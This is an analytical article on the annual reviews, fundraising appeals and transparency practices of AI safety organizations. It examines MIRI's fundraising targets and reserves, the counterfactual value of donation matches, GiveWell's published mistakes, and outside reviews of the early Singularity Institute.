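# Annual Reviews, Fundraising Posts and Anniversary Accounts of AI Safety Organizations

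## The organizations, their documents and their readers

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, university centres and grantmakers that try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Few sell anything, and they depend on gifts and grants. Most regularly publish accounts of what they did, what it cost, what went wrong and how much money they want next. These accounts make up a good part of the field's written history, and their writers usually needed to impress their readers.

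### Five organizations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of the five. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It stated its mission on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* in the Timelines wiki on Issa Rice's website. It later turned to the mathematics of making such systems safe, and since about 2022 it has mostly tried to warn the public about them. The investor Peter Thiel was an early donor. Later money came from holders of cryptocurrency and from Open Philanthropy, which gave $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. In 2018 MIRI explained that its research had become "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would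 not publish a result without a specific reason.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on clear thinking, grew out of MIRI. Anna Salamon, who worked at MIRI, began the effort that led to CFAR in 2011 because people seemed to reason badly about AI risk. In December 2016 CFAR announced a new focus on AI safety. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists six grants from Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020, totaling about $3.6 million. The last was an "exit grant" to cover roughly a year of costs while Open Philanthropy ended its support.

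The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in 2016 to study how to build AI systems that reliably benefit people. Open Philanthropy provided most of its initial funding.

80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible, and it has steered many of them towards AI safety. It dates from October 2011, according to Timelines' *Timeline of effective altruism*, a chronology of the movement to find the most effective ways of helping others. Open Philanthropy became its largest donor. 80,000 Hours measures its success in plan changes, meaning people who changed their career plans because of its work. Until 2019 it weighted these people by expected impact and called the sum impact-adjusted significant plan changes (IASPC). It then replaced this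 measure with discounted impact-adjusted peak years (DIPY) and criteria-based plan changes (CBPC).

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the grantmaker in the group. It began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, which dates the separation to June 2017. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy has funded work at all four of the other organizations, so its staff have been among the most important readers of what those organizations publish.

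### Kinds of document

| Document | Usual author | Main reader | What it is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual review | Director or senior staff | Donors, the board, close followers | Account for one year's work, spending, errors and plans |
| Fundraising appeal | Director or fundraising staff | Anyone who might give soon | Bring in a stated sum by a stated date |
| Strategy update | Director | Donors, other organizations, recruits | Explain a change of plan |
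| Retrospective | Current or former staff, some time afterwards | Peers and critics | Judge the body's own earlier work or claims |
| Anniversary account | Founders or long-serving staff | Newcomers and the wider public | Tell the whole life of the organization |

Organizations mix these kinds of document freely. MIRI (2017) put its strategy update and its appeal into a single post. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering, combined its annual review with a request for $400,000. CFAR included its review in its appeal in 2014 and 2015, then on 16 December 2017 split the material into four documents: an impact report, a retrospective, a fundraiser and an update about its venue. Combining a review with an appeal is awkward for the author, who admits failures to the same readers they are asking for money.

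Accounts without a request for money are rarer, and useful for comparison. MIRI had planned its first formal fundraiser since 2019, but found that it held just over two years of reserves and published a status update instead (MIRI 2024). The update is an imperfect example of what an organization writes when it does not need money, because MIRI knew it would soon have to ask the same readers for donations.

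Anniversary accounts often take the form of an interview. For example, 80,000 Hours interviewed its co-founder Benjamin Todd on its own podcast about the organization's successes and mistakes over roughly twelve years.

### Who pays

The main donors are individuals, a few large grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Most of the money SFF distributes comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF made its first grants in 2019 and allocated about $34 million in 2025, most of it to work on AI.

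MIRI's appeal of December 2025 had a target of $6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised $1,802,437 from what MIRI calls small donors and $1.6 million from SFF, together 57 percent of the target. The same announcement reports a new $10 million gift from Moskovitz, nearly three times what the campaign raised. "Small" is also relative. When Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, closed an earlier drive, it had raised $631,957 from 263 people, or about $2,400 each. An author who knows these proportions has reason to write with a few large donors in mind, even when the appeal is addressed to thousands of readers.

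SFF's $1.6 million was a matching grant, money that a large donor promises to pay only to the extent that others give. Thiel matched gifts to the Singularity Institute, up to $100,000, as early as the winter of 2005–06. AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers, told donors that up to $50,000 of SFF matching remained available until 31 March 2026, and that they had to email a receipt and agree that SFF might contact them. These checks suggest that SFF takes its condition seriously, but they do not establish the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the organization, the programme or the gift. If SFF would have found another way to give MIRI the $1.6 million, the small donor's dollar did not get MIRI a second one. If SFF would have spent the money on another AI safety group, the donor's gift moved it from one good cause to another.

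Appeals also use a few terms for financial need. Reserves are money in hand, and runway is how long that money would last at planned spending. The Center on Long-Term Risk aims for twelve months of reserves. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, puts the end of its runway at mid-December 2026 on a baseline budget and asks for $3.9 million to do more than that budget allows. A short runway shows that an organization needs money to survive, but not that it could spend more money well. GiveWell popularized the phrase "room for more funding" to describe how much more money an organization could use well, and for what. Timelines' *Timeline of GiveWell* records a period of about a year when GiveWell judged that the Against Malaria Foundation, one of its favourite charities, had no such room.

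### December, and the forums

CFAR posted its appeals on 28 December 2013, 26 December 2014 and 23 December 2015. MIRI's campaigns of 2017 and 2025 both closed at midnight on 31 December. The most obvious reason to ask in December is American tax law, under which a gift counts towards the deduction for the calendar year in which the donor makes it. People also expect to be asked then. GiveWell hurried to have its first website ready by December 2007 because it thought the month was a particularly good time to get attention. The end of the year is also a natural time for a review, and adding a request for money to a review takes little extra work. Some appeals come at other times. MIRI held a drive in the summer of 2015, and matching deadlines can move an appeal to the spring.

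The organizations publish their appeals on their own websites and on two public discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded. MIRI posted its 2025 appeal on both. Many readers of these sites already know the organizations, some are donors, and anyone with an account can reply to a post. One reader of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and its budget for the last several years. The reader granted that secrecy might be reasonable towards large private donors, but thought it "a poor strategy for raising substantial public money". A MIRI employee replied in the thread. In December 2019, CFAR held an open question session on LessWrong during its fundraiser, and the session drew 329 comments.

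An exchange like this shows a later reader objections that the author had not thought of or had preferred to leave out, which a brochure would never do. But the questioners are a narrow group who mostly share the organizations' view that advanced AI is dangerous, so they question budgets and output far more than whether the work should exist at all. The host is not neutral about fundraising either, since *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (habryka, 2025) asked LessWrong's readers for about $2 million to keep Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, going for another year.

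### Where the public confessions come from

These organizations picked up the habit of publishing their own failures largely through GiveWell. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, started it in 2007 to find charities that could show evidence of results. Because GiveWell demanded that charities open their files, it would have been hard to justify keeping its own closed. Its blog post *Transparency, measurement, humility* (27 December 2007) explained that however hard the staff worked, "we can always be wrong", so they wanted as many outsiders as possible in the conversation.

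In the same month as the post on humility, the founders were promoting GiveWell in blog comments and emails, some of which deliberately concealed who they were. Within about two weeks of the post, GiveWell had published a founder's apology for "astroturfing" (faking grassroots support) and a statement from its board. The board imposed penalties and published them, along with a recording of its meeting.

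GiveWell's first annual review, *Year 1*, appeared a few months later, in the middle of 2008, and covers April 2007 to April 2008. Its summary table lists successes and "Concerns and shortcomings" for each of four goals and grades them. GiveWell gave itself B+ for research, B for its website, B+ for start-up tasks and C for publicity. The C averages some good press with the false identities, which GiveWell conceded had damaged its reputation "justifiably". An outsider might have given a lower grade. By the end of the year, GiveWell's *Overview of progress and new evidence since 6/19/2008* had reversed the top priority that the board agreed in September, putting research ahead of the amount of money moved to charities. It also explained why the earlier reasoning had failed.

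GiveWell's openness was not only damage control, because it began before the scandal. Publishing its reasoning and sources was part of its original model, and *Revisiting GiveWell* (2009), a post on the arts-policy blog Createquity, describes published records, including those of board meetings, as part of what had set GiveWell apart. The same post places the first self-evaluation among GiveWell's efforts "to get itself back on its feet". The more self-critical practices, such as the grades and the column for faults, came after the scandal.

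A mistakes page is a public list that an organization keeps of its own errors. GiveWell had one, titled "Our Shortcomings", by about 2009. Around that time, *Giving is believing*, a post on the development-economics blog Aid Thoughts, called the practice laudable but raised the suspicion that GiveWell was "airing their laundry for the sake of extra publicity". Agarwalla (2022), in *Some benefits and risks of failure transparency*, says GiveWell has kept such a page since it was founded, which may be a year or two too early.

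These pages change, and the changes are easy to miss. In 2015 GiveWell's page still listed premature hiring, website downtime and staff hours lost to managing volunteers. Today GiveWell leaves out missteps that mainly hurt its own productivity or growth, and those three entries are gone, though the page still lists its covert marketing in 2007. The rule is sensible for donors, who mostly want to know whether they can rely on the research, but it makes the page less useful to anyone studying how the organization grew.

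The practice spread from GiveWell through a small, overlapping group of people. Karnofsky, who also wrote a well-known critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, wanted to be able to document a project's failure and discuss it in public, and made "accountability" a criterion for grants from GiveWell Labs. 80,000 Hours, whose mistakes page goes back to a review of June to November 2012, was for a time a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an umbrella charity. The Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, each have a page called *Our mistakes* that follows the same pattern.

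Not every organization adopted a mistakes page. When Agarwalla listed which ones had done so in March 2022, Open Philanthropy was among those without one, which is odd because it began as an offshoot of GiveWell. By Agarwalla's account, it had changed its stance on transparency in 2016 after concluding that openness did not directly serve its goals as it did those of GiveWell, which exists to advise the public. A sceptic could add that Open Philanthropy already had a main donor and so had less to gain from admitting mistakes. The two explanations fit the facts about equally well.

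### Their value as evidence

These documents are useful to historians because staff wrote them within weeks or months of the events, often before anyone knew how a project would end, and because the documents' dates are usually firm. But the staff's salaries depended on how readers received them.

An organization's account of its past also changes with what it is asking for. In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI (2025) said that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research "to try to make it possible to build such AIs without catastrophic outcomes". On its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, its stated purpose was to create such an AI. By 2025 MIRI was asking for money to raise the alarm about a race to build them, and its appeal left out the founders' intention to build one themselves. The appeal's description isn't false, since anyone who means to build a friendly AI has to work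 out how to avoid a catastrophe, and a one-sentence history has to leave something out.

Tax filings and grant databases offer some check on money and formal purposes, but for much of the rest, the organizations' own accounts are the only record. The Timelines chronology of CFAR tabulates its main workshops by year, using CFAR's year-end posts: seven in 2013, nine in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017. The row for 2016 is blank because CFAR seems to have published no annual review for that year, when it changed both its president and its focus. To estimate the total number of workshops, the compiler had to divide the 909 alumni CFAR claimed on its home page in July 2017 by a guessed workshop size, which gave between 28 and 36.

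## How a fundraising appeal is put together

MIRI's December 2025 fundraising appeal has all the usual parts, and it includes most of the figures behind the request, so readers can check the arithmetic. MIRI (2025) put the target, the match and the deadline in the opening lines for people who would read no further. The body of the post then covers the danger from AI, the year's successes, the plans and the finances before returning to the target, match and deadline.

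### Successes, urgency and plans

The main success was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president. It argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and Yudkowsky and Soares gave interviews that drew millions of views. These figures measure attention, but MIRI wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and it told readers that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. Its best evidence of influence was that some members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking. MIRI did not name them, perhaps for good reason, so donors had to take this on trust. MIRI added in a footnote that the book had cost far more than it earned.

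A recap like this is also weak evidence about the work new donations will fund. In the forum comments, someone replying on MIRI's behalf conceded that the planned projects were unlike anything the staff had tried, which made it "hard to draw on the past". But the book does show that MIRI can do an unfamiliar kind of work competently.

MIRI based its claim of urgency on the danger itself and on the chance that the next few years might be "an especially important window of opportunity". Ten years earlier, Soares (2015) had called that year a critical moment and expected gifts made then to go much further than gifts made several years later. Both claims could be true if the danger keeps growing, but they don't help a donor decide which year to give. Urgent appeals can also reduce donations to later campaigns. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists MIRI's habit of advising donors to give now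 among the possible reasons its 2019 drive disappointed, since that advice had plausibly led some donors to give in 2017 and 2018 instead.

The plans were mostly about hiring. MIRI had about seven people in communications and wanted to hire more to follow AI news, measure which arguments persuade people, and maintain relationships with allies. It did not know whether it would hire one or two people or many more, partly because its funding was uncertain. Its governance team wanted to turn general research on halting AI development into proposals that a politician could use.

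### The sum behind the $6 million

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, made up of roughly $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, a heading that covers most of the governance work. It wanted two years of spending in reserve and expected to end the year with $10 million. The target follows:

2 × $8 million − $10 million = $6 million

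SFF had promised up to $1.6 million of the $6 million as a match, which left $4.4 million for donors. The stretch target of $10 million fits the same rule of holding two years of spending, although MIRI did not say so. Added to the $10 million MIRI already had, it would cover two years at $10 million a year, about the upper end of its projections.

How much an organization needs to raise depends heavily on how many years of reserves it wants. In its previous appeal, MIRI (2019) described reserves of 1.25 to 1.5 years as "exactly where we want to be". In December 2025, it had $10 million in reserves and an annual budget of $8 million, which is 1.25 years. By the 2019 standard, it needed at most $2 million more, and arguably nothing. The twelve-month standard of 2015 would have required only $8 million, $2 million less than it had.

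MIRI's stricter rule predates this appeal. MIRI (2016) mentioned a two-year runway as part of its long-term plan, and at the end of 2024, when MIRI held $16 million and was not running a fundraiser, it gave two years as its general aim. It had also changed its strategy since its last campaign and could not tell which of its old donors would still support it. These are decent reasons to hold more cash, but MIRI could have paid for all of 2026 without receiving another dollar. Donations towards the $6 million would mainly provide security for 2027 and the confidence to hire before then. A donor who took the talk of a short window literally might have wanted MIRI to spend the money faster.

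The two-year rule also means that each dollar added to the annual budget adds two dollars to the target. If MIRI had planned to spend $7.1 million again in 2026, the same calculation would have given a target of $4.2 million.

### A missed target and a record

According to MIRI's June 2026 recap, donors gave $1,802,437 and SFF gave $1.6 million in matching funds, for a total of $3,402,437, or 56.7 percent of the target. (The recap also gives the total as $3,409,437, but the parts add up to the lower figure.) Without the match, MIRI received 41 percent of the $4.4 million it had asked donors for.

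Donors gave most of the money in the last seven days of the year. They gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on 31 December. MIRI credited donors who rallied to secure the full match. The match probably explains some of the surge, but a deadline can produce one by itself. MIRI's 2016 campaign closed on 31 October with no large match on offer, and gifts in the final week nearly doubled the total, according to MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016).

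The recap of the 2025 campaign reports that MIRI fell short of its target but that this was its "largest fundraiser ever". The second claim is true only if matching money is counted. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that the December 2017 fundraiser raised $2,504,625, including a $300,000 match from three professional poker players. With matching money included, the 2025 campaign raised about $900,000 more than that. Without it, donors gave about $2.2 million in 2017 and $1.8 million in 2025, a drop of about $400,000 before adjusting for eight years of inflation. The number of donors was nearly the same, at 358 in 2017 and about 350 in 2025.

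Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave MIRI $763,970 near the end of its 2017 campaign, and cryptocurrency made up 66 percent of that campaign's total. MIRI might therefore argue that 2017 was an exceptional year. Without Buterin's gift and the match, the 2017 donors gave about $1.44 million, less than in 2025. But this comparison is unfair because it drops the largest gift from 2017 only, and the recap doesn't give the size of the largest gift in 2025.

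An anonymous donor then offered $2.9 million in January 2026 to complete the goal, and Moskovitz gave his $10 million shortly afterwards. MIRI wrote that the gifts had together "roughly tripled" its reserves. Added to the $10 million in reserves given in the appeal, they bring the total to about $26.3 million, so "more than two and a half times" would have been more accurate.

### Ten years of targets

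| Campaign | Targets | Raised | Donors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $250k, $500k, $1.5M, $3M, $6M | $631,957 | 263 | Met two of five |
| December 2015 | $150k, $450k, $1M, $6M | $351,298 | 175 | Met one of four |
| Autumn 2016 | $750k, $1M, $1.25M | $589,248 | 251 | Missed all; later gifts covered the first |
| December 2017 | $625k, $850k, $1.25M | $2,504,625 (with match) | 358 | Met all three |
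| Late 2018 | $500k, $1.2M | $951,817 (with matches) | 348 | Met one of two |
| December 2019 | $1M | $601,120 | At least 259 | Missed |
| December 2025 | $6M, stretch $10M | $3,402,437 (with match) | About 350 | Missed both; later gifts covered the first |

In its summer 2015 fundraiser, MIRI told donors what it would do at several funding targets. With $250,000 it would add one to three researchers, with $500,000 it would grow to ten, and with $6 million it would become "a new MIRI" with a second research team. Listing targets this way informs donors, and one reader thanked Soares for making the effect of a possible gift clearer. It also makes failure almost impossible, because the organization can choose which target to compare its total with. MIRI's summer total passed the $500,000 target but was only about a tenth of $6 million. In December 2015 MIRI set its lowest target at $150,000,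 enough to hold steady (MIRI 2015), although its winter fundraisers over the previous five years had raised $250,000 on average (MIRI, *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes*, 2016).

The following year MIRI replaced its two annual drives with one in the autumn, and missed the lowest of its three targets by about $160,000. It again described the result in two ways, as a shortfall and as its second-largest fundraiser. MIRI thought donors were probably waiting for December, but could not rule out that support was falling. On 22 December it announced that later gifts had covered the gap. This supports MIRI's guess, but less strongly than it seems to, because the original plan had assumed that about a fifth of donations would arrive outside the campaign. MIRI may therefore have already been counting on some of the money that filled the gap.

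In its 2017 appeal, MIRI raised its runway goal from one year to a year and a half, citing its growth (MIRI 2017). It also told long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to fund other projects, which is rare in an appeal. It then qualified this by saying it did not know of anywhere an extra dollar would do more good. Donors gave twice the highest target.

The next appeal shows what MIRI did with the windfall. It had predicted spending $2.8 million in 2018 but spent about $3.5 million, the figure it had given for 2019. MIRI (2018) explained that the extra money went into recruiting workshops, higher salaries, a larger internship programme and better offices, and took this as good news about its ability to use unexpected gifts. A sceptical donor could equally conclude that MIRI's spending rises to meet its income. Either way, the budget and the gap in an appeal depend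 partly on how much donors gave in the last round. MIRI partly acknowledged this in a footnote, which says that its budget model did not include its tendency to spend more when fundraising goes well.

MIRI changed its method again in 2018, aiming to raise as much in one year as it expected to spend in the next. By 25 November it had raised about $4.3 million, and it expected to spend between $4.4 million and $5.5 million in 2019, most likely $4.8 million. Its first target, $500,000, was the difference between the amount raised and the most likely budget, and its second, $1.2 million, was the difference between the amount raised and the highest budget. The lowest budget would have given a target of $100,000. MIRI put this figure in a footnote, explaining that including it in the main targets "would be misleading" when the budget might be anywhere in the range.

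MIRI had a fair point, because the bottom of a range is an unlikely outcome and a donor who saw $100,000 might have thought that MIRI hardly needed anything. That donor would have been partly right, since MIRI already held about a year and a half of reserves, the goal it had set a year earlier. MIRI published the $100,000 figure where a careful reader would find it but kept it off the progress bar, where it would have reduced giving.

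In 2019 MIRI set a single target of $1 million, raised $601,120, and wrote that it had fallen "well short". It offered eight possible reasons without ranking them, including low cryptocurrency prices, a change in tax law, its policy of not publishing most research, and chance, since one to four large donors determine the size of most of its campaigns. The shortfall had little practical effect. The missing $400,000 would have covered about three weeks of the budget planned for 2020, and MIRI began that year with 1.2 to 1.4 years of reserves, compared with the 1.25 to 1.5 it had hoped for.

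During that campaign, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether MIRI expected any large grants that the progress bar did not show. MIRI replied that the gap already accounted for every grant it was very likely to receive, but not for uncertain ones. This is prudent, but uncertain grants can make up most of the funding for an organization funded like MIRI. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant was more than seven times the target that MIRI had just missed, and Moskovitz's 2026 gift followed the same pattern. Small donors who gave because of a gap in December could find a few months later that one large donor had made it irrelevant.

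### When a match changes what a gift does

In a matching appeal, "double your impact" is literally true only if the large donor would otherwise have kept the money or wasted it. GiveWell distinguishes two kinds of match. In an illusory match, the large donor would give the money anyway. GiveWell's *We're offering matching funds to new donors via podcasts* (2019) defines an influence match as one in which the large donor makes "a legitimate commitment to give only if others do", hoping to affect what they give.

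In the summer of 2014, MIRI (2014) invited readers to "double your impact" and help it raise up to $400,000, including matching funds. It dropped matching a year later, and admitted in *Grants and fundraisers* (July 2015) that most of its large donors were happy to give whether or not it raised the matching funds. That summer, the usual matchers gave directly to the campaign. The 2014 slogan was therefore probably untrue for most of the money. MIRI deserves some credit for volunteering this, since few of its readers could have found it out.

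SFF's match in 2025 came with a real condition, but the effect of one gift still depended on what everyone else did. If other donors end up giving D, a gift of size g brings in this much from SFF:

min(D + g, $1.6 million) − min(D, $1.6 million)

When the total would otherwise fall well short of $1.6 million, the formula gives g, and the gift doubles. When other donors have already given $1.6 million, it gives zero. By MIRI's final count, donors had given $1,220,010 before 31 December, so the last day's gifts carried the campaign over the line. But the campaign finished $202,437 above it. Take away any single gift smaller than that and SFF still pays the full $1.6 million, so hardly any donor, and possibly none, changed the size of the match alone, although together they unlocked all of it. Nobody could have known this on Christmas Eve, when the campaign had about $515,000 and a donor could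 reasonably expect each dollar to bring in another. (MIRI's first count, in January, was only just over $1.6 million, which would make the margin much thinner.)

The anonymous $2.9 million gift may have had the opposite effect. On the January count, the campaign was just under $2.8 million short of its goal, and the donor wanted to close the gap. If the donor chose the amount to do that, another dollar from a small donor in December might have reduced this gift by a dollar. *The counterfactual validity of donation matching*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a spectrum from funders who cancel out other people's gifts to funders who respond to a gift with money that would otherwise have gone to something much less valuable. Nobody outside MIRI can say where this donor falls on that spectrum.

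As a rule of thumb, the essay suggests taking a match seriously only when the funder will match gifts to any charity. MIRI's 2018 campaign is a good test, because matching supplied about 37 percent of its total and came from four different schemes, which MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) describes:

- Employers matched more than $62,000 of their staff's gifts. An employer that matches gifts to any charity would usually have kept the money otherwise, so this is about as real as matching gets.
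- Facebook and PayPal matched gifts to any eligible charity on one November morning until a pool of $7 million ran out, which took less than sixteen seconds. MIRI's supporters, some of whom had set alarms, secured $40,072. The pool would have emptied anyway, so they took the money from other charities. That is a gain for someone who thinks MIRI's work more valuable, but it adds nothing to charity as a whole.
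- WeTrust, a cryptocurrency company, divided a pool among 18 nonprofits by a formula that gave great weight to the number of separate donors. MIRI's supporters studied the formula, made 64 qualifying donations and won over 91 percent of the pool. This too was money that other charities would have received.
- Poker players matched $229,000 of gifts to MIRI. One of them, Aaron Merchak, had initially backed a $200,000 pool for just two charities, MIRI and the group administering the match. A donor so committed to MIRI might well have given to it in any case.

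GiveWell originally advised donors to ignore matches. In its 2011 post *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving*, it noted that several donors were planning six-figure gifts to its top charities and would almost certainly have called them matches if asked. It thought that even real matches could make giving less effective overall. GiveWell later softened its position, and in 2019 it offered a match to new donors who had heard of it on podcasts, partly to find out whether its advertisements worked. It said that the matching donor would give no more that year if the new donors did not appear, which leaves open what the donor would have done the next year. In a later post, GiveWell announced more such campaigns but remained sceptical of most claims that a match doubles a gift.

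Jeff Kaufman, a blogger on effective giving who is married to a member of GiveWell's board, thought this was a mistake. In *GiveWell Donation Matching*, he objects that GiveWell checks its matches far less carefully than its charities, and that a real match rewards large donors for "threatening to spend their funds poorly". He was gentler in an earlier post on his own site, *Participating in Donation Matching*, where he treats a match as an invitation to join in, harmless as long as the organizer answers honestly when asked where the money would have gone otherwise.

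Kaufman's objection to real matches is hard to answer in general, but it is weaker against SFF, which would probably otherwise have given the money to another AI safety group. In that case, the match gives small donors some say over which group gets SFF's money. That has some value, but less than the extra dollar for each dollar donated that "matched 1:1" suggests.

Experiments disagree on whether matches bring in more money. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving*, Karlan and List wrote to more than 50,000 previous donors to a nonprofit. Offering a match increased both the number of people who gave and the revenue per letter, but offering two or three dollars for each dollar given worked no better than offering one. In *Small matches and charitable giving*, Karlan, List and Shafir (2011) found only weak evidence of any effect among nearly 20,000 previous donors. Active supporters tended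 to respond well, while lapsed donors ignored the match or were put off by it. In *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, List (2008) found that challenge gifts, which a large donor announces to encourage others, raised contributions in the field, but matches did not.

The large donor's name may matter more than the terms of the match. J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, describes a mailing for the charity TechnoServe in which some letters named the Gates Foundation as the matching donor. People who received those letters were 80 percent more likely to give than people whose letters mentioned no match, though from a starting rate of only 0.5 percent. The researchers suggest that readers took the foundation's support as a sign of quality. SFF's support could be a similar sign for MIRI, whose work is hard for most donors to judge. If so, SFF could get much of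 the benefit by announcing an unconditional grant, and donors wouldn't have to work out how much matching money their gifts had brought in. But all these experiments used letters to ordinary charity donors, and readers of LessWrong may well behave differently.

### Other appeals, and December 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2025 appeal is much plainer. It asks for a single sum to cover planned growth and its usual reserves, and mentions no match. Its account of the year opens with departures, whereas MIRI's opened with a bestseller (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). The executive director stepped down in January, one of his two replacements left in August, and community-building work suffered. The successes are research results, including a contribution to the discovery of "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on narrow bad behaviour starts to behave maliciously in general.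 The centre points to follow-up work by OpenAI and Anthropic, which an outsider can look up more easily than a private remark from a member of Congress. The appeal makes little attempt to create urgency, perhaps because the centre was writing mainly for people who already followed its work.

In its appeal the same season, Forethought argued that money would be unusually useful at that moment because the organization was in the middle of a hiring round with strong candidates and thought it might have to turn some of them away. A donor can check a claim like this a few months later by counting the new staff.

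MIRI's updates in autumn 2026 were about the public debate over slowing AI down, and included a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies of the book. Whether MIRI will have a funding gap to announce in December depends on its next budget. If it started 2026 with the equivalent of $26.3 million and spends the planned $8 million, it will end the year with about $18.3 million, not counting other income. Under the two-year rule, that is enough for an annual budget of up to about $9.1 million. With a budget of $10 million, the upper end of its last projection, MIRI would be $1.7 million short.

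## How outside funders tested the Singularity Institute and MIRI

For most of the Singularity Institute's first decade, its donors had little information about it beyond what it told them. Two outside reviews then examined it in much more depth. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique for GiveWell, based on the institute's public statements. In 2016, after the institute had become MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked computer scientists to review its research before deciding on a grant. Both reviews were mostly unfavourable, but Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, and much larger grants followed.

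### Promises and results, 2000–2011

Yudkowsky proposed to bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence smarter than any human's, in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), some months before he co-founded the institute. He planned to do it with a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. The institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001 and began to take donations. According to *Singularity Institute receives tax exempt status*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI. Donors could expect a definite product, but the stated purpose included no date, so nobody could judge whether the institute was behind schedule.

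The early projects didn't last. The institute launched Flare, a programming language meant to help build the AI, in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, according to Timelines. By the spring of 2003 Yudkowsky was looking for an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract by writing a book about rationality. A year later, the institute explained in its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), that all funds went towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and that his theory of Friendly AI had to be sufficiently complete before the AI project could responsibly begin. This was a big retreat from 2001, but the institute was open about it and had a good reason to wait, since Yudkowsky had come to realize between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily share human morality.

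After that, the institute's goal became less clear. In 2007 it added fostering a research community to the mission on its tax forms. In 2008 it helped fund OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI led by the institute's research director, Ben Goertzel, but the institute lost interest, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. That year the institute changed its mission again, from developing a safe AI to developing "the theory and particulars" of one.

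*SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of eight years of the institute's tax filings, includes a list of the institute's milestones from 2005 to 2009: essays, book chapters, conference talks, an annual public conference called the Singularity Summit, an interview series, LessWrong and a programme for visiting fellows. The list includes no part of a seed AI. In 2007 Thiel and two others gave a total of $323,000, whereas the outsider had expected to find many small donors. The outsider still concluded that the institute handled its money well, and decided to donate.

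In the institute's December 2011 appeal, Louie Helm (2011), its director of development, called the year "our biggest year yet" and told readers that the institute had worked on safe AI longer than anybody. A donor who remembered 2001 might have wanted to hear how much progress it had made in that time. In the comments on *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), a reader advised donors to look up an interview from earlier that year, in which the institute had told GiveWell that it had no immediate plans for new money. Someone replied that the interviewee, Jasen Murray, had represented the institute badly.

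One of the institute's staff went further and said elsewhere that calling this an interview with the institute was a lie. Karnofsky replied that he had asked the institute's president whom to meet and been sent to Murray, and that the president and another senior colleague had corrected the notes before he published them. The staff member admitted not knowing this. If the notes had not been published, donors would have had only the institute's later assurance that it knew what to do with their money.

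### The theft

In November 2009 the institute discovered an internal theft. It reported a loss of $118,803 for the year, or 22 percent of its $541,080 budget. Amy Willey, an intern who had arrived in September, uncovered the theft, and in December the institute made her its chief compliance officer. It is unclear who took the money. Timelines' chronology quotes a statement blaming a contractor, but elsewhere attributes the theft to two former employees.

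The institute disclosed the sum in its tax filing, along with the fact that it was seeking restitution through the courts. The outsider found this in 2011, but few donors read tax filings. Karnofsky, who had read much of what the institute published, knew of no authorized public account that properly explained what had happened or where the case stood. In May 2012, a LessWrong reader was still asking whether the institute had recovered the money.

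The institute defended itself by pointing out that it had reported the theft. It said the board expected donors to punish it for the disclosure but went ahead, partly because it owed them honesty and partly because embezzlers often move from one charity to the next when nobody reports them. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the executive director, knew of another charity that had lost more and told no one. If that is common, donors who punish admissions will end up favouring charities that hide their losses. But this argument defends only the decision to disclose the theft, and Karnofsky's complaint was about how little the institute had explained.

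The institute had recently passed an audit by the tax authorities, but no outside accountant had audited its financial statements. An accountant prepared its tax returns, and in 2012 it was hiring a bookkeeper to prepare its records for an audit of the statements. It had also consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly.

### Is a tiny chance enough?

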